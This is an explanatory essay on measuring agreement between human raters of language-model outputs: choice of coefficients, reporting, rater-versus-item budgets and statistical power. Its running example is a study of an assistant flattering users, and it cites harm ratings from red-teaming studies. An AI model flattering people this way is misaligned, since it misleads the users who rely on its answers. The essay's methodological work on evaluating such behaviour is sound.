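In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), trained evaluators scored 60 model-written interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. The single-rater ICC was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. For the average of three raters, it rose to 0.782 for accuracy and 0.744 for the other two, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Individual scores were therefore fairly noisy, but the averages were usable.

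Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a rater who always scores a point lower than the others. Some count the difference as noise, while "consistency" versions ignore it. Han and colleagues used a consistency version meant for a fixed panel, but each interpretation went to three of four rotating evaluators. According to James, a one-way ICC suits designs where different raters score different items. A one-way ICC would have counted differences in strictness as noise, so the published figures are probably a little too high.

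The ICC also treats an error that all the raters share, such as overrating long answers, as a real difference between items. A high ICC for a panel like Kohli's nine language models would therefore be weak evidence that the panel is accurate.

For yes-or-no votes, Fleiss' kappa is almost the same as the ICC of a single vote, so the flattery study's 0.55 describes the reliability of one rater's votes. By the formula, the share of five raters who call an answer flattering has a reliability of 5 × 0.55 / (1 + 4 × 0.55) = 0.86. James cites Wong and Paritosh (2022), who developed measures of this kind because single-rater coefficients often understate how stable a combined result is.

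### How high is high enough?

Landis and Koch published the best-known scale in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a guide.

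Krippendorff's thresholds are much stricter. Social scientists who follow them rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. They would discard the flattery study's labels, whose agreement of 0.55 is "moderate" by the first standard. Krippendorff's rule is about whether labels are good enough for further analysis, so it is more relevant if a single rater labels each item. It is less clearly suited to a panel of five, whose combined votes are more reliable than any one person's.

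Neither scale accounts for differences in the test material. Suppose two raters each classify any answer correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. If half the answers are harmful, their kappa will be about 0.49. If 5% are harmful, it will be about 0.15. The raters are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second most of their flags are false alarms, so their votes are less useful for finding harmful answers. Agreement depends on both the raters and the items, so a figure from one test set may not apply to another.

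The bands don't apply to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns. If they did, the same 100 pairs of votes would show "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

### What a study should report

The coefficient has to suit the votes:

| Coefficient | Raters | Type of vote | Can votes be missing? |
|---|---|---|---|
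| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Categories | No |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ordered scale | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Categories | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ordered scale or scores | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Categories (AC1) or ordered scale (AC2) | Yes |
| ICC | Two or more | Scores | In some versions |

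A report should name the coefficient, the scale and any weights, and publish the raw table of votes. Readers can use the table to recalculate everything else and spot rare labels. Such a table would have settled the question about SpecEval. James also recommends a confidence interval. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows that a variance formula built into widely used software isn't valid for calculating this interval for Fleiss' kappa. Bootstrapping avoids the formula by redrawing the items at random many times and recalculating the coefficient each time. Anichkov and colleagues did this 10,000 times and redrew whole tasks, because answers to the same task are related.

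Readers also need to know whether the raters voted before any discussion. Two raters who talk until they agree will reach 100% agreement, but that figure doesn't show whether new raters would reach the same verdicts. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for the labels two annotators gave before they settled their differences to produce final labels.

A report should also state which raters each agreement figure compares. *TenetBench* reports AC1 values between 0.731 and 0.840 for pairs of specialists judging whether an answer broke the code, and 0.915 for the model rater against the adjudicated human label. Adjudication removes some individual error, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was more consistent than the specialists.

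The flattery team could report that five raters voted yes or no on all 300 answers, alone and before any discussion. Pairs of raters agreed 80.7% of the time, and 31.3% of votes were "flattering". Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, with a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.61 assuming independent answers. The answers aren't fully independent because each prompt produced three of them, so the team should resample whole prompts, which will probably widen the interval slightly. It should also publish the vote table for each arm, because raters who agree well about the unchanged assistant may find the fine-tuned one harder to judge.

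## How much do raters of model behaviour agree in practice?

Published figures for agreement about model behaviour run from barely above chance to almost 100%. Most of the studies hid the model's identity from raters, so blinding can't explain the range. Differences in the questions raters had to answer explain much more of it.

### Choosing the better answer

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's contractors ranked several answers to each prompt. The contractors whose rankings went into training agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The held-out contractors, who supplied no training data, agreed about 77% of the time, although they hadn't taken the screening test the others had to pass. If ties were rare, random choices would match half the time, so the chance-corrected agreement would be roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

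Three years later, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave raters much more demanding work in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of real work tasks from 44 occupations, with products such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design files. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request and its reference files, then compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Seven models attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

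The experts agreed 70.8% of the time, but this isn't the share of identical votes. A vote counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement between two votes is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

The agreement formula gives half credit when one expert prefers the model's work and another calls a tie. If 62 out of 100 pairs of votes are identical, 18 include one tie and 20 are opposite, the formula gives 71%, although only 62% of the pairs match.

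Random voting would give at least 50% agreement on this measure, so the experts' agreement is at most 0.42 after correcting for chance. Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle ordered votes, although Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and alpha are less suitable here because the votes have an order.

Experts agreed most about the weakest models. The paper's explanation is that these models' work is easier to tell from a professional's. Some of the extra agreement would also arise by chance, because weak models lose most of their comparisons. If a model loses 90% of its comparisons and never ties, two raters voting at random in those proportions will agree 82% of the time. Raw agreement will therefore probably fall as models approach professional standards, even if raters are just as careful.

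The blinding was also imperfect because the team removed model names from filenames but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. The grader falls short of a perfect one by more than those five points, because experts make mistakes and a perfect grader would therefore agree with individual experts more often than they agree with one another.

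Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, nobody votes for a tie, and all mistakes are independent. If each expert is right with probability *p*, two experts agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2 = 0.708$$

which gives *p* = 0.82. A grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time is right only 74% of the time, so it makes about 45% more mistakes than an expert. These assumptions are too simple for work that people judge partly on taste, but they show why a five-point gap can matter.

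The grader also agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models, which is a problem because it is built on one of them. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, for example when they needed internet access. The paper still recommends grading by human experts as the main method.

### Rating text on a scale

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) uses UPHELD, a dataset for which professional writers wrote everyday conversations, such as a chef guiding a novice through a recipe. Models wrote their own versions of individual replies. Five people rated how similar each version was to the original in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue the conversation.

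Average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, which Subasic and colleagues call moderate, although it is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. All five raters gave the same score about a quarter of the time. This is better agreement than it sounds, because unanimity becomes less likely with each extra rater. If each rater independently gave the correct yes-or-no vote 90% of the time, two would agree on 82% of items, but all five would agree on only 59%.

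The study included two control arms, one with random replies and one with rephrased versions of the human reply. Raters agreed most on these, so they could recognise a clearly bad or clearly good match, and they had most difficulty with replies in between. The blinding was imperfect because the human reply was always Option A. Nobody told the raters this, but an attentive rater could have noticed the pattern over hundreds of items.

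*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt changes the political slant of passages that models write when asked to be neutral. To check the study's automatic measure of slant, people rated passages on a five-level scale from clearly opposing a position to clearly supporting it. The raters didn't know which model had written a passage or how the automatic measure had scored it.

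Two people rated the same 95 English passages. They chose the same level for 62.1% of them and were within one level of each other for 89.5%. Kappa was 0.44 when every difference counted as a full disagreement and 0.60 when close ratings received partial credit.

The 89.5% within-one-level agreement can look stronger than it is, because a rater who marked every passage as neutral would be within one level of every vote except the most extreme ones. Raters were two or more levels apart on 10.5% of passages, more than a quarter of those in dispute, although Amayuelas and colleagues describe the disagreements as almost entirely one-step differences in intensity. Even a one-step difference can matter, since the study is about passages like those that one rater calls neutral and another says lean towards support.

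### Agreement about harm

The same raters can agree less about one model than about others. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 red teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, write 726 prompts for four models that accept text and images. Seventeen raters scored the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had answered or whether the prompt had included an image. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.80 overall but notably lower for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

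Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same prompts to four newer models, had 12 raters judge the answers, and published agreement figures for all eight models. The last column below, calculated from their vote counts, shows how many of the votes for any level of harm were for "mildly harmful".

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | "Mild" share of harm votes |
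|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 21% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 14% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 52% |

In the later paper, raters marked 12.9% of their votes on Claude Sonnet 3.5 as plain refusals, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o, the model they agreed about most. These figures don't support Van Doren and Ford's suggestion that agreement on Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low because it refused so many requests.

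The rare-label problem explains only part of the difference in alpha. About 81% of votes for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were "not at all harmful", yet alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A likelier reason is how much of the harm was mild, which is shown in the last column. For the three models with the lowest alpha, about half of the harm that raters saw was mild, and Ford and colleagues report that raters most often disagreed about whether an answer was mildly harmful or not harmful at all. When GPT-4o gave a harmful answer, the harm was usually more obvious.

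As models stop giving blatantly harmful answers, safety testing is left with the cases people find hardest to judge. The overall alpha of 0.80 hides this problem because large, obvious differences between models raise it. The second study's averages can still be useful despite the low alphas, because each GPT-5 answer had 12 votes, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives their average a reliability of about 0.8.

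### When a second study gave a different answer

Eight blind raters in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.135, but an earlier check was much more encouraging. The benchmark uses a model rater to decide whether a predicted research idea matches a later paper. In the earlier check, one expert labelled 80 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the model rater's verdicts. Where the two disagreed, the expert then read the verdict and its reasoning and could change the label. After this review, the expert accepted 36 of the model rater's 40 matches, or 90%.

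In the later study, the eight raters labelled 340 pairs without seeing the verdicts. According to their labels, only 45.6% of the model rater's matches were correct.

Showing the expert the verdicts may well have raised the model rater's apparent accuracy, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* no longer treats the 90% as a measure of accuracy. But this may not explain the full twofold difference, because the researchers also drew a new sample, replaced one expert with eight people, dropped the reconciliation step and gave the raters only brief instructions. The low kappa is another explanation. If raters' standards differ that much, a different lone expert might have accepted far fewer than 36 matches under the original procedure.

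The labels the expert assigned before the reveal would have helped to settle this, because the same person was rating the same pairs, but the paper reports only the reconciled counts.

Another result suggests that the raters and the model rater had different ideas of a match. By the raters' labels, the model rater found only 4.3% of all true matches. In the pool of pairs used for the earlier check, it had accepted about 1.7%. If it accepted a similar share here, the raters would have accepted about 18% of all pairs, roughly ten times as many:

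$$\frac{0.017 \times 0.456}{0.043} = 0.18$$

Random carelessness could explain some of this large gap, since non-matches are so common that even a low rate of mistaken "yes" votes adds up. The difference in instructions could also contribute, because the model rater had a rubric with defined levels and the people didn't. A fair test would give the model and the people the same rubric, and have the same raters label the same pairs with and without seeing the verdicts.

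### Near-perfect agreement on narrow criteria

*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, is at the other extreme. It tests models on 200 professional tasks that involve files such as blueprints, medical scans and maps. The rubrics average about 71 criteria per task. A typical criterion gives a value that should appear in the finished work and the allowed error, and the rater marks it pass or fail.

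Three experts graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996. The work passed only about 70% of the criteria by weight, and chance agreement was 58%, so rare labels don't explain the result. Singh, Yogin and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the factual criteria.

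That is surely most of the reason, but the figure is still surprisingly high. If occasional slips were the only source of disagreement, each expert must have made only about one slip per 1,000 votes while checking spreadsheets, reports and drawings. Readers would need more detail about how the experts recorded their verdicts to trust a rate that low. The study also left out the less important criteria, including many minor formatting checks, so agreement on the full rubrics could be lower.

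High agreement between people also makes it easier to assess a model rater. The benchmark's model rater agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time. Because the experts almost never disagreed with each other, nearly all of the remaining 3.8% must be the model rater's errors. In GDPval, it is harder to separate the grader's mistakes from the experts'.

### The figures side by side

| Study | Task | Raters | Hidden from raters | Measure | Value |
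|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Choose the better answer | Contractors | Model names | Raw agreement | 73% (training group), 77% (held-out group) |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Compare a model's work with a professional's | Three occupational experts per attempt | Who or what did the work | Agreement with half credit for ties | 71% |
| Subasic and colleagues | Compare a reply with a human one | Five per reply | Which reply was human | Average Cohen's kappa | 0.33 |
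| Amayuelas and colleagues | Rate political slant on five levels | Two | Model, automatic score | Exact agreement; weighted kappa | 62%; 0.60 |
| Van Doren and Ford | Rate harm from 1 to 5 | 17 in total | Model, type of prompt | Krippendorff's alpha | About 0.80 |
| Ford and colleagues | Rate harm from 1 to 5 | 12 for the newer models | Model, type of prompt | Krippendorff's alpha, by model | 0.28 to 0.94 |
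| *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* | Match ideas to papers | Eight, at least two per pair on 30 pairs | Model rater's verdict | Fleiss' kappa | 0.135 |
| Singh, Yogin and colleagues | Check work against narrow criteria | Three experts | Model | Raw agreement; Fleiss' kappa | 99.8%; 0.996 |

The figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures of agreement. GDPval's 71% and UPHELD's 0.33, for example, may be close after correcting for chance. The choice of measure can also change rankings within one study. In the red-teaming results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest agreement of the eight models by AC2, the fourth highest by exact agreement and the second lowest by alpha.

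The table probably also overstates how much raters agree across the field. Only about half of the multi-rater papers that Mei and colleagues audited reported agreement, and teams whose raters disagreed badly had an obvious reason to omit it.

Studies are hard to compare even within a single field such as health care. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare Settings*, reviewed 76 studies in which people assessed models' answers about health. Clinical studies mostly used panels of clinicians and rating scales, while public health studies more often used mixed panels and rubrics. Yang and colleagues list subjective evaluators and a lack of standard metrics among the common limitations. "Accuracy" scores from different studies may therefore mean quite different things.

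### Why agreement varies so much

GDPval and MKA make the most useful comparison because both had experts judge professional work without knowing which model had done it. In GDPval, experts gave one verdict on everything from correct calculations to layout, so two who noticed the same faults could still disagree about which mattered most. In MKA, experts used a rubric that set in advance which faults mattered most.

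However, a narrow rubric moves some of the disagreement from the scoring to the writing of the rubric. The annotators who wrote their own rubrics for Patel and colleagues often gave the same answer quite different scores. A team that reports near-perfect agreement on a fixed rubric should therefore say who wrote it and whether another expert would have chosen the same criteria.

Longer instructions don't guarantee agreement either. Subasic and colleagues gave their raters criteria and tips for each quality, and refined the instructions in two paid pilots. But for style, raters were still instructed to judge whether two replies felt as if the same person had written them. Extra detail helps most when it replaces an impression with something raters can check.

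Expertise seems to improve agreement less than one might expect. GDPval's occupational experts agreed no better than InstructGPT's contractors, although they had a harder task. The eight raters in the forecasting study were its authors and members of their research group, so they probably knew the subject well, yet they had almost the lowest agreement of all. A shared understanding of the question may help more. In the study of excessive praise by Vennemeyer and colleagues, two of the authors agreed with each other better than two veteran teachers who were given no training. Experts are still worth hiring when only they can spot the errors, but a team shouldn't assume that they will agree.

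Agreement also depends on the rating scale. With more levels, raters have more chances to disagree slightly, which is why the two kappas for political slant differ so much even though they describe the same votes. In UPHELD's pilots, raters found a five-point scale for style confusing, so the team cut it to three levels. Raters also struggled to choose the more reasonable of two replies when both made sense, and a yes-or-no question worked better. Pairwise comparison is often easier, but apparently not for a quality that people think of as either present or absent.

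### Would a rater vote the same way twice?

Two raters may disagree because they see an answer differently, or because one of them would have voted differently on another day. Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish these causes, but a team can do so by giving raters some of the same items again. Few of the studies above offer evidence on this. The closest result comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev, whose students often contradicted their own scores when they chose between answers directly. Because the format also changed, this result doesn't show how consistently they would have repeated the same task.

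In the flattery study, pairs of raters agreed on 80.7% of answers. Suppose the team brings the raters back and finds that each repeats their own yes-or-no vote 90% of the time, with random slips causing the changes. Two raters with identical views would then also agree 90% of the time. The rest of the disagreement must come from answers on which their views really differ. On those answers, they would agree only 10% of the time, when a slip by one of them happened to produce a match. If *d* is the share of such answers,

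$$0.9(1 - d) + 0.1d = 0.807$$

and *d* is about 0.12. A typical pair would have lasting differences about 12% of the answers, and those differences would cause slightly more than half of their disagreements. If raters repeated their own votes only 81% of the time, slips alone could explain everything, and there would be no reason to look for differences in values.

Raters who remember their earlier votes will look more consistent in the repeat than they are. To limit this, the team could wait a week or two, give the answers new codes and mix them with others that the raters haven't seen. Slips are probably more common on borderline answers than on clear ones, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

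Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people can be unaware of what they chose. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained the choice fluently, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that appeared only in the face they had rejected.

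In a 2012 experiment, Hall and colleagues secretly reversed the meaning of two moral statements that people had just rated. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

Neither experiment used model outputs, and failing to notice a swap doesn't prove that the original choice was random. Someone might prefer the same face every time and still not check the photograph in their hand. But in a 2014 follow-up, participants became more likely to choose the face they had wrongly been given when they saw the same pair again. A rater who sees a recorded vote may therefore adopt it, even if it is incorrect.

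This matters when the flattery team asks raters to explain their votes on answers that split three to two. If it shows them their earlier votes, it may get plausible explanations for votes that were slips, or even ones that someone entered wrongly. It would learn more by hiding the earlier votes, showing the answer again, and asking for a new vote and a reason together.

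## How many raters and how many test items are needed?

The flattery study used five raters and 100 prompts. More prompts would make its result depend less on which ones the team happened to collect, and more raters would do the same for the choice of raters. Reading time is limited, so a team usually has to trade one for the other.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the team plans a follow-up in which raters score flattery from 1 to 5, and every rater scores both arms' answers to every prompt. For each prompt *i* and rater *r*, the team subtracts one arm's score from the other's:

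$$d_{ir} = \delta + u_i + v_r + e_{ir}$$

Here δ is the true average difference between the arms, *u* is how far the difference on this prompt departs from that average, and *v* is how far the difference this rater sees departs from it. Everything else goes into *e*, such as a slip or one rater's odd reaction to one poem. Averaging over *N* prompts and *K* raters gives an estimate of δ with variance

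$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{NK}$$

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give this formula in slightly different notation for psychology experiments.

"Rater variance" measures how much the perceived difference between the two arms varies from rater to rater. One rater may find the fine-tuned assistant refreshingly plain, while another barely notices a change. It doesn't include general strictness, which cancels out when the same raters judge both arms.

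### Splitting a budget of 300 votes

Suppose the team can collect 300 votes per arm, and the item, rater and residual variances are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the three parts.

| Items × raters | Item part | Rater part | Residual part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0200 | 0.0017 | 0.150 |
| 100 × 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 0.104 |
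| 60 × 5 | 0.0042 | 0.0040 | 0.0017 | 0.099 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 | 0.0017 | 0.110 |

With one rater, nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing whether that person is typical. With ten raters, most of it comes from having only 30 prompts. The residual part is the same in every row because the total number of votes is fixed, so it has no bearing on which split is best. For a budget of *B* votes per arm, the best number of raters is

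$$K = \sqrt{\frac{B\,\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{300 \times 0.02}{0.25}} \approx 4.9$$

The best split moves when the variances change:

| Item variance | Rater variance | 300 × 1 | 100 × 3 | 60 × 5 | 30 × 10 | Best number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.150 | 0.104 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.101 | 1.5 |
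| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.287 | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.134 | 9.8 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.148 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 11.0 |

Raters should respond to the arms in much the same way when the rubric consists of narrow factual checks, which favours more prompts. Judging a matter of taste, such as humour, probably favours more raters. The best number of raters also rises with the number of votes, reaching about ten at 1,200 votes per arm with the original variances. A team that always hires three raters will therefore move further from the best split between raters and prompts as its studies grow.

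The variances have to come from a pilot or an earlier study of the same kind. A pilot with five raters gives only a rough idea of the rater variance, so it makes sense to try several values, as in the table. Small mistakes make little difference. In the first row, for example, three raters do almost as well as five.

### Power

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose the smallest difference the flattery team cares about is 0.3 points. If the team knew the standard error in advance, 60 prompts and five raters would give it 86% power to detect that difference.

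In practice, the team has to estimate the rater variance from the same few raters, so the test must be stricter. Under the approximation that Judd and colleagues recommend, power is about 79% with five raters, 75% with ten and 50% with three. Three raters therefore give much less power than ten, even though their standard error is slightly smaller. With one rater, the team can't estimate the rater variance, so it can't test whether other raters would see the same difference.

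Adding items can't make up for having too few raters. With three raters and a rater variance of 0.02, the standard error can't fall below 0.082, even with a million items. Judd and colleagues show that power then levels off below 100%, which many researchers don't expect. They cite a field of psychology in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 stimuli. Studies that rate language models tend to have the opposite imbalance, since Mei and colleagues found that three raters and 170 items were typical. With the variances above, such a study has a standard error of 0.095. Doubling the raters would reduce it to 0.073, compared with 0.089 for doubling the items.

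Radiologists have for years calculated how many readers and patients a study needs. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used data from five radiologists who had looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculated the size of a new study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 in accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eight radiologists would need scans from 134 patients, six would need 170, and five would need 213. Three radiologists would not be enough even with 2,000 patients.

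The five readers would need only 126 patients if the researchers wanted a conclusion about just those five people. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers to support a claim about readers in general, and otherwise limiting the claim to the readers in the study. The flattery study's test of the new system prompt (p = 0.023) treated the prompts as a sample but the five raters as fixed, so it is evidence only about how those five raters would judge new prompts.

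### Giving raters different prompts

So far, every rater has read every prompt. Judd and colleagues show that if each rater casts the same number of votes, it is more efficient to give the raters different items. Suppose each of the five raters gets 60 prompts of their own and still scores both arms' answers to each. The study now covers 300 prompts, and the standard error falls from 0.099 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{300} + \frac{0.02}{5} + \frac{0.5}{300}} = 0.081$$

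This suits language models better than radiology, because new prompts are much easier to get than new patients. But the team would need 300 held-out prompts, and if no two raters rated the same prompt, it could not take majority votes or measure agreement.

A compromise is for all five raters to rate the same 20 prompts and for each to rate 40 more that no one else rates. This requires 220 prompts, gives a standard error of about 0.087 and leaves enough overlap for a rough estimate of agreement. Judd and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which each group of raters shares its own set of items.

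### What the simulations found

Researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology have studied the same trade-off by simulation. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulator that the later studies build on. It generates labels for a large pool of imaginary people and two models. Model A's labels follow the same distribution as the people's, and so do Model B's before the simulator alters them by a chosen amount. Model A is better by construction, so the researchers can see how many votes a test needs to show it.

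Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to real sets of ratings, such as social media comments scored for toxicity. They report that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures. With a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could give stronger results than spreading them over more items.

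A follow-up paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), extended this to labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", and found that the best split depended heavily on the measure. The table gives the smallest total number of votes that produced a significant result on three of the datasets, with a 30% alteration to model B. D3code contains posts that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness.

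| Data | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the spread of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 votes, 1 per item | 1,000 votes, 120 per item |
| DICES | 1,000 votes, 1 per item | 500 votes, 80 per item |
| D3code | 2,500 votes, 2 per item | 1,000 votes, 140 per item |

A total of 500 votes at 80 per item covers about six conversations, which is too few to judge a chatbot's safety. The simulation probably produces such a low number because it scatters model B's errors at random, so almost any handful of items will reveal them. A real assistant might flatter people mostly about their business plans. The difference between arms would then vary a lot from prompt to prompt, and the formula would give a higher number of prompts. *Forest vs Tree* acknowledges that it tried only one kind of error, and that checking the results with real votes was beyond the laboratory's budget.

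The simulated task also differs from the flattery study, in which people judge what the models wrote. The simulated models label existing text, and people supply the answer key. Homan and colleagues explain that the method could be adapted by simulating the ratings each model's outputs receive, but their experiments don't do this. The simulations are good evidence that the measure matters, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of votes.

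### Why the measure changes the best split

If 60% of people would call an answer flattering, the majority label is "flattering", just as it would be if 95% would. Once an answer has enough votes to settle its label, more votes on it add nothing, while another prompt adds a new comparison.

In *Forest vs Tree*, extra votes per item could even hide the difference between the models. The simulator gave each model as many responses per item as there were human votes, so as the votes increased, model B's correct responses increasingly outvoted its random errors. In one example with 2,500 votes in total, model A came out ahead in 86% of simulated tests when the votes were spread over 2,500 items, but in only 41% when 25 items got 100 votes each. This wouldn't happen in the flattery study, because each arm answers a prompt only once.

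Measures of spread compare the shares of people and of model responses that chose each label, and they need many votes per item to detect much besides noise. If people and a model both split 60–40 between two labels, one vote from each side would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, so the measured gap would average 0.48 although the true gap is zero. With 100 votes from each side, the average falls to about 0.06, so a real gap of 0.2 becomes easy to see.

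There are exceptions on both sides. On a dataset with 12 possible labels, comparing majority labels worked best with 100 votes per item, presumably because it takes more votes to identify the most popular of 12 labels. For one measure of spread, the confidence interval was narrowest with one to eight votes per item on the five real datasets, but the p-value was lowest with 40 to 240. The best split between items and votes per item can therefore depend on whether a team wants a significant result or a precise estimate.

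### Following raters from item to item

The earlier simulations treated every vote as if it came from a new person, but real raters usually judge many items and bring the same habits to all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by bootstrapping real votes in three ways, redrawing raters as well as items.

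| Scheme | What the computer draws | Effect of drawing a lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Items, then raters, keeping each rater's votes on all the items | Every item is affected |
| S2 | Items, then a separate set of votes for each item | Leniency mostly averages out |
| S3 | Batches of items, then items within each batch and one set of raters for the whole batch | The whole batch is affected |

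S1 needs data like DICES, in which every rater judged every conversation. S3 suits the toxicity data, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments. S2 works with either, but it ignores who cast which vote.

The next table gives the smallest budgets that produced a significant result when the researchers altered 30% of model B's responses. "Average error" is a measure of spread, the average gap between the model's and the people's label shares.

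| Data and measure | Ignoring who voted (S2) | Following raters (S1 or S3) |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority labels | 5,000 votes, p = 0.019 | 5,000 votes, p = 0.045 |
| DICES, average error | 1,000 votes, 40 per item, p = 0.020 | 1,000 votes, 100 per item, p = 0.032 |
| Toxicity, majority labels | 500 votes, p = 0.035 | 2,500 votes, p = 0.009 |
| Toxicity, average error | 500 votes, 9 per item, p = 0.011 | 1,000 votes, 20 per item, p = 0.034 |

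Following raters raised the p-value or the budget in every row. The difference was larger when only 20% of the responses were altered. On DICES, comparing majority labels then required 25,000 votes to reach significance under S2, and did not reach it under S1 even with 50,000.

An analysis that treats all votes as independent in effect divides the rater variance by *NK* instead of *K*. In the study with 60 prompts and five raters, this shrinks the rater part of the variance from 0.004 to 0.00007 and the apparent standard error from 0.099 to 0.077. If the arms were equal, a test at the usual 0.05 threshold would find a difference about 13% of the time instead of 5%. With 100 prompts and three raters the rate would be 22%, and with 300 prompts and one rater it would be about half.

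The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact budgets. DICES was the only dataset in which the researchers could follow every rater across every item. The toxicity data has five votes per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same five people. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values began to resemble those from the toxicity data, which suggests that some of the difference between the two datasets came from the number of raters rather than the subject matter.

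### Are three to five raters enough?

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of this research for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) call the usual one, three or five raters per item "often insufficient". They say researchers often need more than ten, though about 1,000 votes in total can be enough if the split between items and raters per item suits the measure.

That verdict is fair for studies of how opinion is spread but too sweeping for majority labels, where the team's own simulations did best with one or two votes per item on three real datasets. For a difference in average scores, the worked example gives about five raters for 300 votes per arm. Three to five raters is therefore a reasonable default for a modest study of averages or majorities, but three is risky if the results need to generalise to other raters, and five won't reliably show whether opinion is split 60–40 or 80–20.

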